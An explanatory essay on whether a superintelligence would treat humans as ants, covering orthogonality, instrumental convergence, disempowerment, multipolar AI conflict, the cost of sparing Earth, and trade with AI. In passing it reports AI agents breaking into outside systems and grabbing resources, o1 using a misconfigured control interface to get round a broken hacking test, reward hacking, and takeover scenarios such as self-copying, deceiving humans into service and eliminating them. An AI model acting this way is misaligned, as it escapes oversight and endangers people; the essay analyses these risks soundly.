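# Whether AI systems could come to treat humans as ants

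## What it means to treat humans as ants

Superintelligence usually means an AI system, or a group of systems, that far outperforms humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. People who fear what one might do often compare humans to ants. A crew building a motorway destroys an anthill because it is in the way and the crew has no reason to go round it. In the analogy, a superintelligence drives humans extinct in the same way, without malice. In a stronger version, several AI systems fight one another over the planet, and none of them gives any weight to humans.

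*Superintelligence* is often used in the sense the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in 2014, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) repeats: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every human doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. The word can also refer to a group of AIs. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that a "massive cluster of AIs" smarter than all of humanity together would count.

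An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. A language model that only answers questions is barely an agent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that the same model becomes one when software lets it make a plan, carry it out and revise it as results come back. *Alignment* is the match between what an AI system does and what its developers and users intend. A system is misaligned if its goals or behaviour depart from those intentions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

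### Three claims in one picture

The ant comparison combines three claims about AI: that it is vastly more capable than humans (capability), that it gives human interests no weight (indifference), and that it can act on its own goals and nobody can stop it (power). With few exceptions, all three are true of people in relation to ants, which is probably why the comparison seems like a single idea.

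In machines, superhuman capability, power and indifference to human interests don't always occur together. A chess engine outplays every human and gives no weight to anyone's interests, but it can only move pieces. A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would have capability and power without indifference. An agent can do damage long before it is superhuman if it has enough access or can get it. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were not superintelligent. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel on such incidents: "These models are not evil. They're amoral."

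The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) similarly lists three conditions for AI to escape human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. People decide much of that environment, such as which systems an AI can reach and what permissions it has. The power claim therefore depends, at least at first, on what humans hand over, whereas ants have no control over the equipment a motorway crew gets.

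It is disputed how much people could protect themselves by withholding access from AI systems. *Examining Popular Arguments* replies that a superintelligence could hack its way to whatever access people withheld, and that people who plan to notice the danger and switch the machine off badly underestimate it. If so, a large enough lead in capability would give an AI system power even if people tried to withhold it. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is more careful about linking capability to power. He discusses chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, and observes that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Humans became dominant through groups, culture and technology as well as intelligence, though AI systems could have those too.

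Carlsmith's other observation weakens the analogy more. Neither chimpanzees nor ants steered human evolution, but humans will control much of the process that produces AI. They therefore have a chance to keep AI from being indifferent to them before it matters, though they may not know how. DT Next's *Loss of control* quotes Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with superintelligence: "We haven't yet figured out how to make AI care about humanity."

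### Why intelligence does not guarantee concern

People have used human history to argue both for and against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would come to care about humans without anyone's help. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the superior beings may be, and cites how humans have treated less intelligent species. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) reports the opposite argument, that humans grew less violent and more inclusive as they advanced, so a superintelligence should be kinder still. Neither argument deserves much weight, because both generalize from one species.

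Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, presented in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent values for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, on which nearly every point is a possible agent. His examples include a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates decimals of pi forever.

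Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that the thesis would hold even if objective moral facts existed and anybody who fully grasped them felt moved to act on them, because an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for pain that falls on a Tuesday. One may well call this man irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complex motives, and a mind that urgently wished to be stupid, and could rewrite itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

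The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely a real system is to be indifferent. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that any particular goal is easy to install. Separately, he thinks a machine devoted to calculating pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. *General Purpose Intelligence*, by Armstrong, defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Either version is enough to show that intelligence alone cannot be relied on to keep a machine from being cruel. Showing that the systems companies actually build are indifferent to humans would require evidence about those systems.

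Thorstad thinks the evidence from language models is fairly encouraging. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This is a good reply to the fear that a machine would take instructions literally, like a genie, but it reveals much less about motives. Bostrom holds that an agent can know exactly what people value without being motivated by it, and a conversation mostly tests what the model knows.

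### From indifference to harm

Indifference alone doesn't harm anyone, and a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi might do nothing else. The argument that an indifferent AI would harm humans, as people destroy an anthill that is in their way, relies on *instrumental convergence*. This is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

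Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such aims "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, and included self-protection and acquiring resources. Bostrom lists surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources. The last matters most for the ant comparison, and Bostrom argues that even a modest goal may have no natural stopping point. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring equipment to keep checking that there are 32. He remarks in another footnote that humans might be threats to such an agent, and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

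Thorstad objects that the argument needs much more than its defenders have shown. Power may help with a wide range of goals, but that does not show that agents will pursue it, much less that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The catastrophic conclusion follows only for an agent that would accept the ruin of humanity in pursuit of its goals. It therefore depends on something close to the indifference claim, so instrumental convergence cannot be evidence for that claim.

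Tarsney worked the idea out mathematically. He represents an agent's final goals as a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and assumes that the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance about the goals, he treats the function as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. An aim is convergent, roughly, if an agent with such random goals is more likely than not to pursue it. Power meets this condition, to a degree that depends on how power is defined. But Tarsney also proves that no convergent aim can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations we can't predict what an agent will do from the fact that power is useful. The prediction improves for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The argument is therefore more useful for a superintelligence that is already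 close to satisfying the power claim than for the weaker systems that people can study today.

### Indifference, hostility and disempowerment

An AI that treated humans as ants would give their interests no weight, which is different from wanting to harm them. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), an article by the campaign group Rise for Animals, repeats a news anchor's example of putting down poison when an ant gets into her kitchen, even though she does not hate ants. The ant dies whether or not she hates it, but the distinction matters for prevention, because removing hatred from an AI would achieve nothing if the problem is a lack of concern.

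An indifferent agent could also behave exactly like an enemy. Bostrom expects it to have a reason to eliminate potential threats, and humans can unplug machines and build rival ones, which no ant can do. This difference weakens the comparison with ants, but it is not reassuring. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes the Hugging Face attack as following almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not escalate to treating humans as obstacles to overcome or to aiming for a full takeover.

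AI systems could treat humans as ants without killing them. *Disempowerment* is the loss of humans' ability to shape their own future, whether or not anyone dies. People who lived comfortably while AI systems made every important decision would be disempowered if they could not change the arrangement. In Thorstad's account of Carlsmith's argument, one premise is that the problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity, and another is that this would be an existential catastrophe. A reader can accept the first premise and reject the second.

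*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would require great sacrifices or be impossible. For example, AI agents might copy themselves to servers around the world faster than anybody could find and delete the copies. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this active loss of control, and uses "passive" for cases where people gradually lose control by relying too heavily on AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even irreversible loss of control need not mean extinction and could mean the marginalisation of humanity. Many people use the term more loosely, and its loosest sense includes a chatbot getting round a guardrail. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls the term "poorly defined to date". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption can make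 humans lose control without any AI gaining it, which is relevant to wars between AI systems.

### One AI or several

The ant comparison became famous as a point about one dominant AI. In the physicist Stephen Hawking's version, a single superintelligence is like an engineer building a dam, and humans are like the ants whose anthill is in the way. Bostrom calls a superintelligence with no significant rivals a singleton. A *multipolar world* has several AI systems, or groups of them, of comparable power, with none dominant. This might happen if half a dozen companies and governments reached superintelligence within months of each other. Those systems might fight over incompatible goals, either for human principals or for themselves, which is called AI-to-AI conflict. They might also cooperate and leave humans out. Cooperation that works against the interests of the humans responsible for the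 systems is called collusion.

Writers apply the ant comparison to different situations without much comment. *The Singularity Controversy* already used it in 2016 for a "race" of superintelligent agents. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, Stock (2026) does not believe the doomsday scenarios but grants that within 200 years humans might seem like ants to "such superintelligences". In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, Cook uses the comparison for a single superintelligence and a few paragraphs later turns to the swarm of more than 1,000 OpenAI agents.

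A world with many AI systems may well be more realistic than one with a single dominant system, and Christiano expects billions of AI agents. But this changes the claim about power. Unlike a singleton, which can ignore everyone, an AI with rivals has to worry about them. It might find humans useful as allies or workers, or it might have no attention to spare for humans at all. Bostrom conceded that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the convergent reasons in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". If the AI systems cooperate, the group could have a singleton's power, but that would leave unexplained why they would strike bargains with one another and none with humans.

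### Tail scenarios and research programmes

People often describe war between AI systems as a tail scenario that nobody studies in a dedicated research programme. A *tail scenario* is an outcome that people judge improbable but discuss because its harm would be extreme, such as the impact of a very large asteroid. The name comes from the thin ends of a probability curve.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes loss of control as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". People tend to assume the likelihood is low, but neither uncertainty nor thin evidence shows that it is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They say the phrase describes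 the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability estimate. Their evidence stops at systems from mid-2025.

A *research programme* is sustained work with a stated agenda, funding, researchers and questions that results can settle. Work on power-seeking has at least some of these features. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem in 2021, others extended it, and Thorstad and Tarsney have since examined its limits. Work on existential risk from AI in general clearly qualifies, and Thorstad lists nonprofits, government institutes, AI companies, grantmakers and university centres that put significant resources into it. The existence of these organisations does not show that anyone studies wars between AI systems, since an institute could spend its whole budget on deception and biological weapons.

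## The anthill and the dam

Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of the ant comparison in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. One question came from a teacher of AI whose classes always ended up having "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher thought that AI was dangerous in the way any complex, poorly understood code is, because it behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. In the teacher's view, such software has no motives and merely optimizes a function that people wrote. The teacher asked whether Hawking's warnings could be reconciled with this view.

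Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent the worry. He wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with theirs. He compared people to ants living where a hydroelectric project will flood the land. The person in charge of the project probably doesn't hate ants, but would flood the anthill anyway.

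### The argument in steps

Hawking's answer is only a few sentences long and leaves some steps out. With those filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will build a superintelligent AI that is so good at achieving its goals that humans cannot stop it.
2. The AI will give no weight to human survival.
3. The best way to achieve its goals will use up or destroy something that humans need to live.
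4. An agent that gives no weight to a group's survival will not give up anything to spare that group.

Conclusion: the AI will kill humans without wishing them any harm.

The last premise adds little, because it mostly spells out what giving no weight means. Hawking supplied the resource premise in another answer, where he cited Omohundro on the drive to acquire resources. But the dam illustrates only a mild version of this, because it floods one valley and leaves the ants on the other side of the hill unharmed. For everyone to die, the AI would have to take over the whole planet, or at least take whatever keeps people alive.

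The analogy depends mostly on the premise that the AI is indifferent to humans. An engineer who cared about ants could move the anthill or build somewhere else, and greater competence would make that easier. Hawking made indifference a condition, writing "if those goals aren't aligned with ours", and said elsewhere in the session that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. He thought the arrival of such an AI would probably be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and he wanted research on making it beneficial to start straight away. In his answer, he explained how an indifferent AI could be lethal but did not say how likely anyone is to build one.

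Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used a highway instead of a dam in a Guardian film from November 2023. People are fond of animals, he said, but they don't ask animals for permission before building a road between two cities. He expected AI systems that act on their own behalf to treat people the same way by default. Sutskever's road builders care about animals, though not enough to change the route, while Hawking didn't say how his engineer felt about ants.

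Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same point as Hawking on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025. He said that if AIs "don't care about you at all" and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

In an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Superinteligência fora de controle pode ser mais perigosa que arma nuclear* (2026), Soares, unlike Hawking, also gives a reason to expect indifference. Companies train models on hundreds of millions of hard problems, and the models learn whatever tendencies help, including grabbing resources and cheating. The models may keep these tendencies even where they serve no purpose, much as people still like tasty food that is bad for them. He cites the OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems in July 2026 as an example. That incident is decent evidence that training can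 produce aims nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that a model gives human lives no weight, since an agent could cheat and steal without being willing to kill.

### De Garis's artilect war

In *The Artilect War* (2008), Hugo de Garis, then directing a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, writes about a more hostile kind of machine. He calls machines of godlike intelligence "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". He estimates that a human brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second, based on 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections that signal up to ten times a second. By his estimate, a handheld artilect could process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second, a trillion trillion times as many. These figures compare processing speed, not intelligence, and de Garis grants that somebody would still have to make the machine intelligent.

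The people who oppose building artilects, whom Hugo de Garis calls Terrans, fear that artilects may come to see humans as "grossly inferior pests" and decide to wipe them out. In that case, killing humans would be the machine's goal. An exterminator would pursue ants that fled, whereas Hawking's engineer would be just as happy if they left before the water rose.

De Garis predicts a war between humans. It is fought between the Cosmists, who want to build artilects and regard doing so as something like a religion, and the Terrans, who oppose them. The Terrans have to strike before the artilects exist, because afterwards they would lose. The Cosmists expect this and arm themselves. He expects billions of people to die from weapons that humans use on one another, so the paper is a poor source for the idea of AI systems fighting while humans stand by.

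De Garis gets the figure of billions by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, which shows about 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. Three wars, chosen because they were huge, are a weak basis for forecasting a fourth. He also reports that his audiences usually split about evenly on whether humanity should build artilects. That split might suggest a bitter political dispute, but such disputes don't always lead to killing.

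Indifference does appear in the paper, as the outcome the Terrans would hope for. The artilects might leave the planet in search of bigger things and ignore "puny humans". But in Hawking's example, the dam builders also ignore the ants, and the anthill is flooded as a result.

### Where humans differ from ants

Ants did not design or train humans, whereas people have some control over how AI systems turn out, as Carlsmith observed. Those systems will also have a history with the people who made them. Soares thinks the control is more limited than it seems. He says developers grow modern AI like an organism and do not understand what happens inside it, Exame reports. If so, developers can make a mind without choosing its goals. Still, an AI that learned from human writing seems more likely to have some attitude towards humans than an engineer is to have one towards a particular anthill.

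Humans also own and run the power stations, chip factories and data centres on which AI systems depend. The data centres would soon stop if every human died today, whereas a dam does not need the ants near it. Soares accepts this, and thinks that a sufficiently capable AI would find it fairly easy to kill everyone, for example with an engineered virus, but that the real obstacle would be becoming self-sufficient, which requires an automated supply chain. He thinks people might build one for it, and mentions Elon Musk's plans for factories whose robots build more robot factories. Human ownership of infrastructure could therefore protect people for years and then stop protecting them, even if no AI took anything by force.

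Unlike ants, humans can threaten an AI or try to persuade it. The threat might save them or, as Bostrom expects, give the AI a reason to eliminate them. Persuasion may not favour humans either, because a person who tries to change the AI's mind might end up changing their own. Secondo Piano News' *Perché l'IA è pericolosa?* (2026) is an Italian transcript of Tucker Carlson's interview with Soares, who says that a superintelligence would also be better than any human at persuasion and charisma.

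Construction crews have destroyed enormous numbers of anthills, but humans have not exterminated ants, which still live almost everywhere. Taken literally, the comparison predicts that AI systems would kill people in some places and leave most of them alone. Soares gives a better comparison for extinction when he tells Carlson that humans wiped out many other species as a side effect, not out of hatred. Ants can survive in the spaces that people leave. Humans need farmland, clean water and a tolerable climate, so they would probably fare worse than ants if something else were remaking the planet. How much worse depends on how much of the planet it tried to remake and whether it would give up anything at all to leave people alive.

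### What it would cost to spare humans

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks why an AI that was indifferent to humans would not leave them alone. His first answer is that living things contain energy that the AI could use to do whatever it wants slightly faster. He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day, though he warns that he had not checked the calculation for years. The Sun offers vastly more energy overall, but the AI can take both, provided it gets more energy out of the biosphere than it uses to extract it.

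The AI could also kill people indirectly. If it surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's light, the Earth would freeze. Soares's remaining reason is that a humanity that had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this. Another commenter on the post disputes that, arguing that even several superintelligent guards for every human would use very little of such a civilization's resources.

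The most detailed reply comes from Paul Christiano, whom the thread names only as Paul. He thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. (These estimates are rough. Another commenter first gave a 50% chance that more than 99% of people would die, then lowered it to about 20%.) His main complaint is that Soares doesn't say how much the AI would gain by killing humans. Christiano guesses it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth habitable would also slow the AI's growth, but by closer to a month than a year, and he thinks this delay would reduce what it could eventually have by a minuscule share.

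If sparing humanity took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference could decide whether the AI did so. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences will probably be messy, and that there are many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilization that created it. It could also come to dislike that civilization slightly, which would be just as decisive against sparing it.

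He also gives a stranger reason an AI might spare humans. Some other civilization might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have beaten their creators, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare humans just in case, since doing so would take few of its resources. Soares finds most arguments of this type unconvincing. He does think an AI might plausibly store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but few people who ask why an AI would kill them have that kind of survival in mind.

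Soares answers the main point by saying he was writing about an AI that doesn't care at all. He considers it moderately likely that a real one would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but doubts that this would save the people alive today. Humans who set out to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, which would change nature greatly. An AI with a slight fondness for humans might likewise replace them with a version it liked better. The post states that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, but it only points to arguments for this claim, and Christiano says he has never seen a plausible one.

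The two also disagree about what would kill people, which matters for the version of the ant comparison with several AI systems. Christiano considers total indifference a possible cause but a less likely one than three others:

- Powerful AI systems might fight each other, and need to grow fast or seize resources from humans in order to win.
- A fairly weak AI might kill many people during its takeover, because it could not otherwise make them back down or be sure that they were harmless.
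- An AI might want something specific that is incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a data centre.

When he wrote the reply, he thought that conflict between AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A delay of a few days makes almost no difference to a civilization in the long run, but it could make one side lose a war, and with it a large share of everything there is. An AI that would otherwise have willingly used a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive might therefore decide that it couldn't risk the delay. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the winner would have less need to hurry, and human survival would depend mainly on whether it cared about humans.

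### The price of sunlight

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed the argument that superintelligences would spare the Earth because doing so would take few of their resources. He was responding to people who want AI development to speed up and who say that the solar system is so big that superintelligences would have no use for the Earth. He calculates how much sunlight a superintelligence would give up by leaving the Earth its share.

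The Earth blocks sunlight like a disc with the radius of the planet, R, which is about 6.4 million metres. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth, it has spread over a sphere whose radius is the distance to the Sun, d, about 150 billion metres. The share of the Sun's output that falls on the Earth is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

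The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. An AI with a Dyson sphere would have to give up that share of the Sun's energy to leave a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77.18. The share falls within Christiano's guess of between a trillionth and a billionth.

Keeping only human bodies alive would take even less energy. A person runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. The real requirement would be higher, because crops turn only a little of the sunlight they receive into food, and people also need a warm planet.

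The calculation also assumes that the AI leaves the Sun intact. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with its energy, most of which is in its mass. An AI that wanted as much computation as possible might therefore take the Sun apart. A gap in the shell would then no longer light the Earth, so the AI would have to leave a star behind or provide light some other way. That might also take only a small share of the AI's resources, but the figure of 4.5 parts in 10 billion doesn't measure that share.

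Yudkowsky concludes that the price hardly matters. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something, so whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Humans could not count on luck either. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. In a separate argument, MIRI's essay also rejects the hope that people could buy their sunlight through trade.

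The point about luck is a weaker reply to Christiano than it looks. Humans would have built the AI and dealt with it from the start, so they would not be one random item among billions. But Yudkowsky is right about the case he set out to address, an AI that gives humans exactly zero weight. It would not give up anything for them, however small. An AI that gave them slightly more weight could easily give up a few parts in 10 billion of its resources. Sutskever's road builders are fond of animals and still don't move the road, but moving a road would take a far larger share of their resources.

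Yudkowsky's critics could also ask why a superintelligence would want all the sunlight. He replies that if OpenAI built an AI that went off to live in the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies make money from systems that keep going when a problem is hard. His example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, during a test of its hacking skills. The program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to launch a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret answer.

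This is good evidence of persistence but not of unlimited resource-seeking, because o1 was looking for one answer and stopped once it had it. Yudkowsky's point about competition is stronger because it doesn't require every AI to seek unlimited resources. In a world with many superintelligences, a single one trying to capture all the sunlight would be enough to darken the Earth, unless the others stopped it.

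### Ants with devoted helpers

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that building an AI that wants what people want, the obvious remedy for indifference, might not be enough. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, assumes that the humans really do follow their instructions, and asks whether the ants would be well served. The chapter consists largely of imaginary memoirs by these humans.

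In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. The ants presumably wanted protection, and humans who enjoy killing anteaters seem likely to provide it. But the humans can act as they like, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them next to ant colonies, and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans, but this system gives them the most satisfaction on average. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards.

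This resembles a familiar problem in AI, in which a system scores highly on its stated goal in a way its designers never wanted. Conitzer points out that people could have foreseen the usual examples. It is easy to see what is wrong with a machine that turns everything into paperclips. An AI as far ahead of humans as humans are of ants might do something its designers could not have described, let alone forbidden.

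An obvious precaution is to allow humans only actions that the ants would recognize. Another memoir describes what happens under this rule when a fungus is killing the colonies. The humans have studied disease and know exactly what is happening. They may steer an infected ant away from its nest, because ants can understand an ant going somewhere else, but they may not develop an antifungal, because that is far beyond anything an ant could understand. They do their best within these limits, but many colonies still collapse.

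The two memoirs show a trade-off. Freedom allowed the humans to farm anteaters, but the restriction that would have prevented this also ruled out the cure. Conitzer doesn't claim to have covered every kind of alignment, and he says a scheme that avoided all the problems in his memoirs would be very interesting. He also suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest kind of AI in mind, one that people could still instruct sensibly. Their methods may work well for such an AI but fail for one as far above humans as humans are above ants.

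Whether people would ever be in the ants' position depends on whether some things will always be beyond human understanding. The anteater farm isn't one of them, since it takes a minute to explain to a person. Conitzer considers the possibility that humans could follow anything important given enough time and help from AI, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. He mentions quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively a century after it was developed. This example is weak support for his doubt, though, because people can use quantum physics without an intuitive grasp of it. Physicists who can't picture what an electron is doing can still calculate what it will do, and engineers design working electronics from the results, whereas an ant can't use an idea it doesn't understand.

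## Why people do not trade with ants

People sometimes suggest that a superintelligence would trade with humans instead of killing them. A common reply is "We don't trade with ants." Katja Grace (2023), writing on the AI Impacts blog, took the reply literally and asked why people don't.

She thinks the reply assumes that ants have nothing people want, and that people could simply take anything they did want. But ants could do plenty of useful work, such as clearing buildup from pipes, cleaning the outsides of tall buildings, chasing other insects off crops, or carrying glue to cracks that human hands can't reach. People couldn't get much of this by force, because destroying a colony would leave them with only some dirt and a few crumbs.

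Grace also estimates what the work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. She guesses that $5 would be enough to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day. Human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, and diners might object to the ants, but ants do seem able to do some useful work for people.

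Grace argues that people don't hire ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can explain the job to an ant or promise to pay it. Ants may also lack the memory and stable identity needed to keep a promise for even five minutes. Even very crude communication would benefit both sides, for example if people could tell the ants in a kitchen that they would get a plate of honey in the garden if they left and be killed if they stayed.

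AI systems can already talk to people. A superintelligence might have ideas that no human could follow, but Grace doubts that this would prevent trade, since a deal about moving out of the way needs only simple ideas. She concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and that humans will then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to people. She adds that this may not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so humans could keep some niche uses for a while.

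Her argument is a good answer to the claim that a large gap in power makes trade pointless, but it doesn't show that humans would get good terms. An AI has no reason to offer people more for leaving than the resources it would take to remove them by force. People would also need somewhere to go, whereas ants that leave a kitchen can live in the garden.

### Bees, monkeys and servants

Some people who replied to Grace brought up honeybees, which are useful to humans despite a huge gap in intelligence. Beekeepers breed them selectively, sometimes by artificial insemination, and subdue them with smoke. They take the honey, leave corn syrup in its place and kill queens that don't cooperate. If humans were useful to AI in this way, they might survive as livestock, which would still be disempowerment. Another commenter answered that an exploitative exchange is still a trade, and that bees can leave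 if they don't like it. Being able to leave would be little comfort to humans unless they had somewhere to go.

Monkeys are a more encouraging example. In Bali they steal tourists' belongings and return them for snacks, which one commenter took as evidence that trade requires only communication. But the monkeys also hold something the tourists can't easily take back, such as sunglasses, which gets them a better offer than communication alone would.

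Anyone who can understand an offer can also resent it. One commenter guessed that between 0.1% and 20% of people, depending on the population, would respond to a demand to leave their homes by sabotaging the deal and trying to hurt whoever proposed it. An AI might therefore find humans more trouble to deal with than talking ants.

The most serious objection in the replies was that humans are dispensable. Human arms and brains are the best possible equipment for very few goals, so an AI that kept people only for their labour would replace them when it had something better. Someone answered that AI can't currently do anything without humans, but that would change if people built the automated factories Soares has in mind.

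Stock bases his argument on AI's present dependence on people. He imagines a moderately intelligent AI deciding that it would be easier to trick humans into serving it than to fight them. It would get them to build power stations, make advanced chips and dig up rare earth minerals, while letting them believe that it was serving them. Stock jokes that people are already doing all this, often late into the night, and that it requires little of the AI. He concludes that a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of them.

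Stock's own sketch of how an AI could get rid of humans, which he doesn't expect to happen, weakens this conclusion. The AI waits 100 years while people build robots, train them to do everything humans do, and come to rely on AI for transport, food and communication. Then it switches itself off and the world goes dark. Long before that, the robots could have taken over the work humans do for the AI. Stock is right that humans are useful to AI now, but much of that work makes them easier to replace.

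Another reply to Grace suggested that trade would last only while AI was fairly weak. An AI about as capable as one person would trade with useful human organizations, and an AI as capable as an organization might still trade a fair amount. An AI as capable as all of civilization would have little reason to trade. The commenter wondered whether humans could give the AI something it needed early on in return for a tiny share of the universe later. People would need to know whether the AI's promise was sincere, and if they could tell that, they might also be able to build a safe AI. The AI might also like authentic human products, or just like having humans around, though keeping humans around for that reason would be more like keeping a zoo than trading.

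### Comparative advantage and its limits

Economists have a well-known reason to expect trade even with a partner who is better at everything. A person has a *comparative advantage* in producing something if they give up less of other goods to produce it than their trading partner does. Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour either making designs or cleaning rooms:

| | Designs in an hour | Rooms in an hour | Designs given up per room |
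|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Human | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up one design for every room it cleans, while the human gives up only a tenth of a design. Both are better off if the AI gives the human half a design per room. The human can then clean 10 rooms and get 5 designs instead of making 1, and the AI gets 10 clean rooms for 5 designs instead of 10.

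However, the AI will never give more than one design per room, because it could clean the room itself in the time it takes to make one design. The human can therefore earn at most 10 designs an hour. People need energy, land and materials to stay alive. If the resources that support the human for an hour could run the AI for an hour instead, they are worth 100 designs to the AI, ten times as much as the human can earn. The human could buy them only if they would run the AI for six minutes or less.

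An AI that could take the resources without a fight would do even better by stealing. It would gain 100 designs by stealing but at most 9 by trading, since it would save 10 by not cleaning the rooms and have to give the human at least 1. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living or stop the stronger side from robbing the weaker. This is a good reason to share Yudkowsky's doubt, in the essay on sunlight, that humans could buy their share of the Sun's energy.

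### Wages when AI can do all the work

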